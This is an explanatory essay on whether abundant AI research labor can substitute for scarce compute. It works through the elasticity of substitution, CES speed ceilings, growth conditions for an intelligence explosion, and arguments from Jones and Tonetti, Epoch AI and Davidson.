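# Substitution between research labor and scarce physical inputs in AI progress

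## The inputs to AI progress and what the elasticity of substitution measures

Progress in artificial intelligence comes from research, which uses two broad kinds of input. One is research labor, meaning the thinking, coding and analysis that people and, increasingly, AI systems do. The other is physical and consists of computing power ("compute") and the chips, factories and power plants behind it. A company can get more AI labor by running more copies of a model it already has, but to get more compute it has to wait for someone to make the chips and connect them to a power supply.

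Labor and compute may therefore grow at very different speeds, and the effect on AI progress depends on how well one can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If plentiful research labor can make up for scarce compute, AI systems could speed up their own development many times over. If it cannot, the extra researchers, human or artificial, will mostly wait for computing time. Some researchers expect the inputs that AI cannot supply to hold progress back, and some expect abundant labor to make it possible to work around them. Others think the outcome depends less on σ than on how much each improvement in AI helps produce the next.

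### What AI research uses

The list below follows *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which presents economic models of AI speeding up AI research. The last two entries add the supply chain behind compute.

| Input | Use in AI research | Can AI systems supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human research labor | Thinking, coding and analysis by people | No, though AI can take over some of the tasks |
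| AI research labor | The same work, done by AI systems | Yes, given compute to run them on |
| Experiment compute | Testing research ideas | No |
| Training compute | The training run that produces a released model | No |
| Inference compute | Running trained models, including models that do research | No |
| Data | Text, code, practice tasks and other material that models learn from | In part, since models can generate some of it |
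| Chips and chip factories | Providing the hardware | Design work, yes; building and manufacturing, no |
| Electricity | Powering the data centers | No |

Any of these inputs can become the bottleneck. Human labor could be the bottleneck if AI agents handle only some parts of the research process and lack, for example, the taste to choose good projects. Experiment compute could be the bottleneck if ideas must be tested at large scale before researchers can trust them. A shortage of inference compute would limit how many AI agents can do research at once, and a shortage of training compute or good data would hold back the models even if the research went well.

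AI can contribute cognitive work beyond software. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) say AI could automate research and design at semiconductor companies, such as the chip designer Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC, without robots. Better designs give more computing power per chip from existing factories. Building and running factories, and mining the materials for them, is physical work, which Davidson and colleagues expect to be automated last. They estimate that it takes about three months to train a new leading model and many months to bring new chip technology into volume production, while a new factory takes years. AI also brings in revenue and investment that can be spent on chips, but chips cannot be bought faster than factories make them.

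Compute has competing uses. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much of three companies' research and development spending on compute went to the training runs behind released models. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024. At two Chinese companies, it was 22.6% (MiniMax) and 12.3% (Z.ai) over roughly the year to mid- or late 2025. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the calculations is probably somewhat smaller than their share of the spending.

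Labor and compute are also harder to separate than the table suggests, because AI labor runs on chips. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), a launch post from July, reported that the share of the company's research compute devoted to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. An agent-workday measures running time, so 3.1 of them need not equal 3.1 days of a skilled person's work. But running more agents leaves fewer chips for experiments unless the total number of chips grows.

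### Substitutes and complements

Suppose a bakery makes pastry with a mixture of butter and margarine. If the price of butter rises by 10% relative to margarine and the bakery responds by using about 30% more margarine per kilogram of butter, its elasticity of substitution between the two is about 3. A taxi company cannot replace a driver with a second car, so if drivers' wages rise by 10% relative to the price of cars, its ratio of cars to drivers hardly changes and the elasticity is close to zero.

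The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used when their relative price changes by 1%. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When inputs are complements, the scarce one limits what the plentiful one can do. At σ = 0, they work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

When research labor becomes cheaper relative to compute, its share of a research company's budget falls if σ is below 1 and rises if σ is above 1. For example, if AI makes labor 10% cheaper relative to compute, a company would use about 7% more labor per unit of compute at σ = 0.7, which is too little to offset the fall in price, and about 20% more at σ = 2, which more than offsets it. Economists can therefore try to estimate σ from what companies buy and the prices they pay.

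In AI research, more labor can save compute through careful design and selection of experiments, or by testing ideas at small scale first. But an idea may eventually need a large and expensive test that no amount of thinking can replace. Whitfill and Wu (2025) set out both arguments in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and then estimated σ from data on four AI companies. Their estimate was 2.58 when they counted raw compute and approximately zero when they counted experiments close in size to the largest training runs.

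### The CES formula and the speed ceiling

To get from σ to a prediction, economists need a formula for output. The usual choice is the CES production function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution":

Y = [α·K^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is compute, L is research labor and Y is the research effort they produce together. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labor at the starting point. The exponent ρ is a transformation of σ that is negative when σ is below 1, zero when σ equals 1 and positive when σ is above 1. The formula above is undefined at σ = 1 because it divides by zero, but its limit as σ approaches 1 is the simpler Cobb–Douglas function, Y = K^α·L^(1 − α).

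The formula has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles output whatever σ is. The value of σ affects output growth only when one input grows faster than the other.

Now fix compute at K = 1 and let labor grow without limit. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and L^ρ shrinks toward zero as L grows (with ρ = −1, for example, L^ρ is just 1/L). The labor term drops out of the brackets. What remains is α, raised to the power 1/ρ, so output approaches

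α^(1/ρ)

and can never pass it. This is the speed ceiling, the most that progress could speed up if research labor became unlimited while compute stayed where it is. If σ is 1 or more, the labor term keeps growing and there is no ceiling.

The table shows research effort as a multiple of today's, with compute fixed and α = 0.5. The value 0.7 comes from a study of labor and capital in US manufacturing that skeptics of rapid AI progress have cited. The value 2.58 is the higher of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

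| σ | 2 times the labor | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |

In the row for σ = 0.7, for example, ρ is −0.43, and 10 raised to that power is 0.37. The average of 1 and 0.37 is 0.69. Raising 0.69 to the power 1/ρ, or −2.33, gives 2.4.

The three rows are almost the same with twice the labor, but at 100 times the labor the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of almost ten. This makes σ hard to measure, because when the ratio of labor to compute has changed only by a factor of two, the data look almost the same with or without a ceiling. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that many estimates come from such a narrow range, while forecasts of rapid AI progress need the formula to hold over several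 factors of ten. CES assumes that σ is the same at every ratio of inputs, but nobody has tested that assumption at such extreme ratios.

The ceiling is also very sensitive to σ as σ approaches 1. With α still at 0.5, the ceiling is 2 at σ = 0.5, 32 at σ = 0.83, and 1,024 at σ = 0.91. Two economists who both consider labor and compute complements could therefore disagree by less than 0.1 about σ but by a factor of about 30 about how fast AI could progress.

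The ceiling also depends on α, the weight on compute, which gets less attention. With σ at 0.7, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the ceiling from 5.0 to about 17, while raising α to 0.7 lowers the ceiling to 2.3. When both inputs start at 1, α is the percentage rise in output from 1% more compute. For a company that minimizes its costs, this equals compute's share of spending, as Cunningham and colleagues show. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If all the rest were compute, α would be two thirds and the ceiling at σ = 0.7 would be only 2.6. This illustration is rough because the estimate predates the spread of coding agents, but it shows that α = 0.5 is only a convenient round number.

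With K units of compute instead of 1, the ceiling becomes K·α^(1/ρ), so doubling compute doubles the ceiling.

### From one speed-up to growth over time

So far the formula compares two situations, one with more labor than the other. It leaves out two things that matter over time. Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, which pushes progress up. New ideas also tend to get harder to find, which pulls it down. Whitfill and Wu put both into one equation, a "law of motion" for the quality of AI algorithms:

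Ȧ = θ·A^φ·F^λ

- A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability. If A doubles, the same result takes half the compute.
- Ȧ is the rate at which A increases.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall scale.
- φ (phi) describes how past progress affects further progress. Above 1, each proportional improvement makes the next one easier to find; below 1, harder.
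- F is research effort, given by the CES formula with research compute and labor as inputs. Whitfill and Wu write the weight on compute as γ (gamma), which does the job that α did above.
- λ (lambda), at most 1, allows for the fact that many researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.8, a fivefold rise in effort makes progress only about 3.6 times as fast.

AI progress feeds back into research through labor. Whitfill and Wu consider the point at which an AI system can fully replace a human AI researcher and needs c units of compute to run. Total research labor is then the human workforce plus the number of AI researchers, which equals A times the stock of inference compute divided by c. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers without any new chips.

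They then hold all compute fixed and ask when growth in A becomes explosive, meaning that its growth rate rises without bound. The answer depends on the total power of A on the right-hand side of the equation once AI labor far outnumbers human labor. If that power is exactly 1, A grows exponentially, so each doubling takes as long as the one before. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and on paper A reaches infinity in finite time, though in practice it would meet physical limits first. Below 1, each doubling takes longer. To show how much σ matters, the examples below all use φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration.

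If σ is below 1, growth is explosive only when φ is above 1. Fixed compute caps F, so research effort levels off however many AI researchers there are, and further increases in A stop raising it. The only remaining feedback is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. In the example, the total power is φ, or 0.4, and each doubling of A eventually takes about 52% longer than the last. Whitfill and Wu consider φ above 1 fairly implausible, because it would let a human workforce of constant size produce explosive progress with no AI researchers at all. Evidence from other fields supports this view, since according to Cunningham and colleagues the corresponding figure is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

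At σ = 1 the condition is φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1. There is no ceiling, but doubling the number of AI researchers less than doubles research effort, because effort grows in line with A^(1 − γ). After the penalty for parallel work, the feedback through labor adds (1 − γ)λ to the exponent on A. In the example, the left side of the condition is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so progress still slows, though less sharply, with each doubling of A taking about 15% longer than the one before.

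When σ is above 1, the condition is φ + λ > 1. As labor becomes very large, the fixed stock of compute stops mattering, and effort grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers. The weight γ therefore drops out of the condition, and the loop through labor adds all of λ. In the example, φ + λ is 1.2, so growth is explosive, and each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last.

The condition for substitutes, φ + λ > 1, is often rearranged as λ/(1 − φ) > 1. The left side is the returns to research, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cunningham and colleagues explain that when growth is steady, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. A researcher can therefore estimate it from these two growth rates without knowing φ and λ separately.

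AI progress could still speed up a lot even if the conditions for explosive growth are not met. With σ = 0.7 and α = 0.5, very abundant AI labor could raise research effort to almost five times its current level before diminishing returns erode the gain. The conditions also assume that compute is fixed, which is reasonable over months but much less so over years. When compute grows, the ceiling on research effort rises with it, and if labor and compute are complements, the long-run growth of research effort is tied to the growth of compute.

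### What past trends can and cannot predict

Many forecasts of AI extend trend lines for compute or for algorithms. Both trends come from a period in which several inputs grew quickly together. Davidson and colleagues note that each past advance as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took an exponential increase in compute, data and human effort. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of the growth rates. Staff at the leading AI companies increased two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. For algorithmic efficiency, they use an estimate of about threefold growth a year, while other estimates range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold, depending on the scale and on which parts of model development they cover. They assume that research effort also tripled each year,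 which puts the returns to research at about 1. If labor and compute are substitutes, that is the border between progress fizzling out and accelerating.

When labor and compute both triple, research effort triples whatever the value of σ. A forecaster who extrapolates the trend in algorithmic progress can therefore ignore σ as long as the two inputs grow at roughly the same rate. Once AI labor grows faster than compute, the extrapolation will be wrong, and the size of the error depends on σ.

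Suppose that in one year research labor grows 30-fold while compute triples as before. With α = 0.5, research effort grows about 7-fold at σ = 0.7, 9.5-fold at σ = 1 and 14-fold at σ = 2.58, all above the old trend of tripling each year. If compute instead stops growing, because power or factories run short, the same rise in labor increases effort 3.1-fold at σ = 0.7. That is so close to the old trend that a forecaster watching progress that year would see nothing unusual. If labor grew another 30-fold the next year with compute still flat, effort would rise by only about 44% at σ = 0.7, far short of another tripling. At σ = 2.58, that second rise in labor would increase effort roughly 25-fold.

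More research labor does little in the short run to speed up the construction of factories and power plants, so a surge in AI labor is not by itself a reason to forecast faster growth in compute. That growth could even slow if capital or electricity runs short. If σ is below 1, slower compute growth would eventually slow algorithmic progress as well.

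## The case that inputs AI cannot supply will hold progress back

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries whose productivity grows quickly tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Farm machinery let fewer people grow more food, food became cheap, and people spent most of what they saved on other things. Productivity in teaching and nursing grows more slowly, so they take up a growing share of spending. As that share grows, the slow industries have more influence on how fast the whole economy can grow. Economists call this the Baumol effect, or "cost disease".

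The argument, as applied to AI research, is that AI will make thinking and coding abundant, and progress will then depend on whatever stays scarce, such as computing power for experiments. The economists who developed the argument mostly study whole economies, for which they have decades of records. Researchers at Epoch AI have since applied it to AI companies.

### How the remaining tasks limit output

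*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) puts Baumol's argument into a model of automation. In the model, the economy's output comes from many tasks, combined in a CES formula with σ below 1. People do each task until a machine can do it, and then capital replaces them completely. Machines are therefore perfect substitutes for people within a task, but extra output from one task does little to make up for a shortage in another.

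Suppose machines do 90% of the tasks and people do the other 10%, all tasks matter equally, and σ is 0.5. Then ρ is −1, and total output is the reciprocal of the average of 1/X, where X is a task's output. Every X starts at 1. The table shows what happens if the machines improve and the people do not.

| Output of each automated task | Total output | Automated tasks' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
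| 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 47% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 10 | 0% |

In the last row, 1/X is zero for the automated tasks and 1 for the rest. The average is 0.1, so total output is 10, its maximum. Growth slows well before output reaches that limit. Raising the machines' output from 100 to 200 adds only about 4% to the total, because by then almost all spending goes to the tasks that people do. The right-hand column shows the Baumol effect.

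Output can pass this limit if people get better at their tasks or if machines take over more of them. In the example, automating half of the tasks people still do raises the limit from 10 to 20. If the people who did those tasks move to the other half, each task there gets twice the labor and the limit doubles again, to 40.

The economy can therefore grow steadily as long as automation keeps spreading. Aghion and colleagues show this with a case in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The share of tasks that people do shrinks toward zero, yet labor still earns around two thirds of all income because its few tasks are essential and expensive. So growth can stay ordinary even when automation is almost complete. When the same model describes the production of ideas, tasks that are hard to improve can prevent explosive growth there too.

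### Weak links and the projected path of growth

Two of the three economists, Charles Jones at Stanford and Benjamin Jones at Northwestern, have since taken the argument further in separate work. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones calls the limiting tasks "weak links". A desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Charles Jones still expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era and considers faster growth a real possibility, but he thinks weak links will delay the large gains until machines can do the vast majority of tasks.

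To estimate the delay, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 0.3. They rely mainly on research on substitution between labor and capital, including a review of many studies with an average elasticity of 0.3 and two recent papers with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. In those studies, companies can respond to prices by automating more tasks, which makes substitution easier, so Jones and Tonetti treat the estimates as an upper limit for σ. They also point to computers' share of US business income, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If σ is below 1, an input's share should fall as it gets cheaper, as computers' share has since the boom.

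The same framework gives a simple formula for the most that an unlimited supply of one input could do. If the input accounts for a share s of total costs, making it unlimited multiplies output by

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

This is the same speed ceiling, α^(1/ρ), with α replaced by 1 − s, the cost share of everything else, and 1/ρ written in terms of σ.

Software makes up about 2% of US output, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1% at σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI does all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of output, with unlimited productivity. Output would still rise by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3, but it would more than triple at σ = 0.75. The calculation holds the work done on other tasks fixed, and the gain would be larger if the people whose work AI took over moved into those tasks.

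Jones and Tonetti project growth with a model in which automation leads to more automation. New ideas make machines better at each task, better machines take over more tasks, and the larger output funds more research. One version of the model assumes that AI continues the pattern of automation in US private business since 1950. The other assumes that machines throughout the economy start improving as fast as they have in the computer industry.

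| | AI continues past patterns | The whole economy becomes like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' productivity growth minus people's | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Economic growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | In 2060, 13% above the level that constant growth would give | Infinite on paper before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

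Even in the slower version, growth could eventually become very fast. If the share of tasks that need people shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it, growth approaches 19% a year, but only after a very long time. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. The two paths look the same for the next 75 years, so past data cannot show which one the economy is on.

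The projections are fragile. To measure how quickly machines took over tasks in the past, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far each had been automated in different years, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation in private business was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the lower bound on the machines' lead over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The results have also changed between versions. Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft put 2060 income 19% above the old trend, compared with 13% in the March draft. In a May talk with the same title as his essay, Charles Jones showed growth reaching 13% by about 2040 in the faster version.

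The model also differs from an AI company because its research uses the same mix of inputs as the rest of the economy, so it doesn't include a sudden surge of research labor working with a fixed stock of chips. The model supports the bottleneck position by analogy, as an account of how complementary tasks have slowed the effects of earlier technologies.

### Why growth continued after past automation

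One objection is that every earlier wave of automation also left bottlenecks, yet growth continued. Steam engines, electric motors and computers made some tasks very cheap, and people found ways around the tasks that stayed expensive.

Jones and Tonetti reply that growth continued because automation kept reaching new tasks. In their model, US private business would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 if no further tasks had been automated after 1950, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did. Total factor productivity growth is the part of growth that increases in capital and labor do not explain. With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss is at least 57%.

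US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the internal combustion engine, semiconductors and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Charles Jones's essay, quotes Jones as observing that many of these inventions also automated parts of research, for example through better scientific instruments. None of them appears to have changed the long-run growth rate. In slides from February 2026, Jones suggests that great inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could be the latest of them. He calls this view pessimistic but possible.

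The observed 2% trend is stronger evidence than the 87% figure, which comes from a model that assumes tasks are complements and so cannot prove that they are. But the trend has other possible explanations, because population, education and research spending all changed over the same 150 years.

If the reply is right, improving AI researchers while the supply of compute stays fixed is like improving the machines of 1950 without automating anything else. To remove the bottleneck, AI would have to take over making chips, building factories and supplying power, where construction alone can take years.

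### Bottlenecks inside research

Benjamin Jones applied the same reasoning to research in a 2025 paper. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), he argues that research steps that are hard to improve become bottlenecks and limit what AI can add to the production of ideas. He divides research into tasks, some of which AI can do, and like Jones and Tonetti, he uses each part's share of costs.

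Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, with six weeks of thinking and coding followed by four weeks of running experiments. If AI does the thinking and coding instantly, the project still takes four weeks, so research goes 2.5 times as fast. AI researchers could speed it up further only by shortening the experiments. The cost-share formula gives the same answer at σ = 0.5 if shares of time replace shares of cost.

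Some of these bottlenecks may be temporary. A step that needs human judgment, such as choosing which projects to pursue, stops holding research back once AI systems can do it as well as people. Aghion and colleagues' model allows for this, and its growth can become explosive if AI automates every task in producing both goods and ideas. Compute is different because better judgment can reduce the number or size of the experiments that research needs but cannot supply the chips to run them.

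### The ceiling implied by a company's budget

The cost-share formula can also give a ceiling for a single AI company. In an online discussion of his estimates, Whitfill cited a report by the technology news outlet *The Information* that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. He called these the best data available. Labor's share of the total, s, is 700/1,700, or about 0.41. Since 1/(1 − s) is exactly 1.7, the ceiling is 1.7 raised to the power σ/(1 − σ).

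The table shows research effort as a multiple of its starting level, with compute fixed.

| σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 119 |

At the value of σ that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, unlimited research labor would speed up OpenAI's research by only about a quarter. At σ = 0.7, it would slightly more than triple research effort. At σ = 0.9, the ceiling is so high that it hardly matters, but 100 times as much labor would still increase effort only about fivefold. People who expect bottlenecks can therefore accept a σ fairly close to 1 and still predict a moderate speed-up from the first hundredfold increase in labor, though not from a millionfold increase.

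These ceilings are rough. If the $700 million includes people who do not work on research, labor's true share is smaller and the ceilings are lower. The calculation treats compute as the only other input, which leaves out data. It also assumes that the company minimizes its costs. If the company could not buy as many chips as it wanted, it would spend too little on compute, so labor's share of spending would overstate its contribution and the true ceilings would again be lower. The ceilings also apply to a fixed stock of compute, and OpenAI's has grown since 2024.

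### Epoch AI's argument from manufacturing

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (2025), is the best-known version of the argument about AI companies. It responds to the idea of a "software-only singularity", in which algorithms improve explosively while the stock of chips stays fixed. Earlier work at Epoch AI had judged this about as likely as not if research labor were the only input to progress. Erdil and Barnett think that assumption is most likely wrong, because research also needs data from experiments.

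Proponents of this view point out that, among the areas of software Epoch AI had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest progress in algorithms, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter for progress, though, as they acknowledge, it does not show how well labor could replace experiments. They also observe that programmers had already automated much of their work, first with software libraries and then with AI coding tools, but research had not sped up dramatically. This evidence predates most of the growth in AI research labor in 2025 and 2026, and it mainly concerns how research tasks combine with one another.

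Erdil and Barnett had no estimate of σ from AI research, so they borrowed the value of 0.7 that the economists Oberfield and Raval had estimated for labor and capital in US manufacturing. They concluded that complementarity of this strength would make a software-only singularity "fizzle out after less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency". To go further, companies would need more chips, and AI could speed up chip production only if the whole semiconductor supply chain, and probably much of the wider economy, used it too.

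Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that this evidence is weak. They say that it cannot rule out a σ of 1 or more in AI research, and that whether a singularity happens depends on a number nobody has measured well. Because complementary inputs are common elsewhere, they treat a software-only singularity as unlikely until better evidence arrives. Forethought argues that σ is probably higher in AI research than in manufacturing. It reconstructs Erdil and Barnett's figure as a ceiling of about six times the current speed, using equal weights on labor and compute and rounding ρ to −0.4. Without the rounding, the ceiling is 5.0 times the current speed.

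### Why the ceiling matters more as ideas get harder to find

A ceiling on the speed of progress does not by itself limit how far AI can improve, since a company could in principle progress at five times the old speed for many years. To show that the acceleration will fade, the argument also needs the premise that new ideas get harder to find.

Charles Jones (2025), in slides on growth theory, writes economic growth as research productivity multiplied by research effort. Research productivity has been falling, so effort has had to keep rising to hold growth at 2% a year. Jones and Tonetti assume a steep decline in research productivity in their model by setting the parameter φ at −2. Each time the stock of ideas doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes eight times as much research.

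The easiest improvements to algorithms come first, and later ones require more or larger experiments. Abundant AI labor can offset this for a time by planning experiments better and wasting less compute. Once experiments are about as efficient as they can be, more labor no longer helps, and progress slows if compute is fixed.

With the illustrative values used earlier (φ = 0.4 and λ = 0.8), σ = 0.7, and equal weights on labor and compute, unlimited AI labor at first makes algorithms improve about 3.6 times as fast as before. This speed-up shrinks as ideas get harder to find. It falls to 2.4 once algorithmic efficiency has doubled and 1.6 after a fourfold improvement, and it is gone after roughly a ninefold improvement. That ninefold gain is close to Erdil and Barnett's "less than an order of magnitude", although a higher φ would make the speed-up last longer.

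From then on, progress falls below its original speed unless research effort grows. With these values, effort must rise by 68% after each doubling of algorithmic efficiency for the next doubling to take the same time. At the ceiling, more labor cannot provide that increase, so the company needs 68% more compute for every doubling.

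## The case that abundant research labor can make up for scarce compute

In April 2025 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, published a reply to Erdil and Barnett. He considers scarce compute the best objection to the idea that AI could keep speeding up its own development through better software alone, but he expects the scarcity to matter later than they do. He thinks σ is most likely between about 0.83 and 1, which would make labor and compute weak complements in the economist's sense, not substitutes. Progress would still have a speed ceiling, but AI could improve a great deal before coming near it.

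His argument has four steps:

1. Research needs compute because it needs experiments. With very abundant labor, a company could run each experiment more cheaply and learn more from it.
2. The low estimates of σ come from other industries, and several differences suggest that σ is higher in AI research.
3. The low estimates also imply that an unlimited number of superhuman researchers could speed up progress only a few times over, which Davidson finds hard to believe.
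4. So σ is probably just below 1, and fixed compute would hold progress back only after AI labor had grown by several factors of ten.

### Getting more from the same chips

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson list what a company could do with a huge number of AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips. The table combines their list with a separate one by Davidson, and its last column gives an obvious limit in each case.

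| Use of abundant labor | Why it saves compute | What limits the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Check code and experimental design before a run | Fewer runs fail because of bugs | Some bugs appear only at large scale |
| Watch every run and stop it once the result is clear | Chips become free sooner | Some effects appear only late in a run |
| Reason more carefully about which ideas to test | Fewer dead ends | Theory is a poor guide to what works in AI |
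| Analyze each result in depth and combine it with earlier ones | Each run yields more information | Old results may not bear on a new idea |
| Optimize code throughout | Each chip does more useful work | Chips have a maximum speed |
| Test ideas on small models and extrapolate | Small runs are cheap | Some ideas work only at one scale |
| Work on prompts, fine-tuning and software tools around a model | These need little compute | The underlying model may set the limit |

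If these savings are independent, they multiply. Four savings that each halved the compute needed for a useful result would together give 16 times as many results from the same chips. In practice they overlap, since a company that catches bugs before a run has fewer failed runs to stop early.

Extrapolating from small models might save the most compute. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute. But according to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

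Another reason for doubt is historical. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* episode, from the second half of 2026, host Dwarkesh Patel asked why AI had not advanced faster if research depends so much on intelligence. He said many researchers were trying to get models to reason in 2022, but succeeded only once companies had far more compute. Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, answered that they would have gone faster if they could have run every experiment at once and without bugs. Plentiful compute later let researchers get results even with flawed code and badly chosen settings. He thinks careful work could have produced interesting results in mathematics with a model as old as GPT-3. If so, better labor could have replaced some of the compute, though researchers actually solved the problem with a mixture of the two.

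### Why estimates from other industries may be too low

Most estimates of σ measure the effects of a change in the mix of labor and capital within about a year. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, and the Cobb–Douglas function, with σ = 1, describes long-run growth well. Davidson explains this using a 2003 paper by Charles Jones, whose later work supports the bottleneck position. When labor suddenly becomes abundant, companies at first lack the equipment to use it, but they eventually invent production methods that suit the new mix. This may take factories decades, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks, so σ would look close to 1 almost from the start.

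One difficulty is that manufacturers adapt partly by buying new machines, while an AI company with a fixed stock of chips can change only how it uses them. It may also need experiments to find out which new methods work. Davidson mentions an extreme case in which AI researchers do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, so that thinking replaces experiments completely. This would be far too wasteful to be practical, because the AI researchers themselves run on chips.

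Davidson also cites the narrow range of the data as a reason to doubt the low estimates, but this doesn't favor either side, because with 1,000 times the labor, the true effect could be larger or smaller than the formula predicts.

The estimates also describe only what happens when a company has more workers, but AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson expects this to loosen the bottleneck, because intelligence matters more in research than in most work. Greater intelligence would probably help more than greater speed. A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast still has to wait for an experiment to finish, but a more intelligent one might choose a better experiment or see that none is necessary. In the CES formula, better experiments act like extra compute and raise the ceiling in the same proportion.

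### Whether experiments stay scarce as algorithms improve

Each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability without buying more chips. Davidson says this undermines the skeptics' argument, which assumes that an essential input stays fixed.

If the number of AI researchers and the number of useful experiments both grow in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, A, then research effort does too, whatever the value of σ, because the CES formula has constant returns to scale. The condition for explosive growth then becomes φ + λ > 1, even if labor and experiments are strong complements. With the earlier illustrative values of φ = 0.4 and λ = 0.8, growth would be explosive at σ = 0.7, whereas it fizzles out if the number of experiments is fixed.

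A skeptic can answer that experiments on models only as capable as past ones teach researchers little about future models. The useful experiments may be near-frontier ones, which use a sizeable fraction of the compute in the largest current training run (Davidson's example is 1%). If a company uses its better algorithms to train a more capable model with the same compute, an experiment at 1% of that scale takes as much compute as before, so compute again limits the company to the same number of near-frontier experiments.

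Davidson doubts that researchers need near-frontier experiments, since they might extrapolate from experiments that are ever smaller relative to the largest training run. He adds that the largest runs have grown much faster than the total supply of AI compute, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it has.

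This historical argument is weaker for individual companies. A company that spends 100 times as much on each model can also spend 100 times as much on tests, and so run as many near-frontier experiments as before. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. By that estimate, the rest could have paid for over 900 experiments that each cost 1% as much as all those final runs together.

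A company could also train smaller models, giving up some performance in each one to learn faster. Greenblatt, who considers large experiments the most likely weak point of AI researchers, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that companies can always do this to fit in more rounds of testing. He thinks they already do so to some extent, which would help explain why the price of using the best models has risen so little since GPT-4.

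Davidson's last reason is that progress may have several routes, and only one needs to work. Small experiments, better tools around existing models, or data that the models generate themselves might be enough. Companies would move to the route where labor most easily replaces compute. But that route might not lead very far, and all of the routes could still depend on large experiments at some point.

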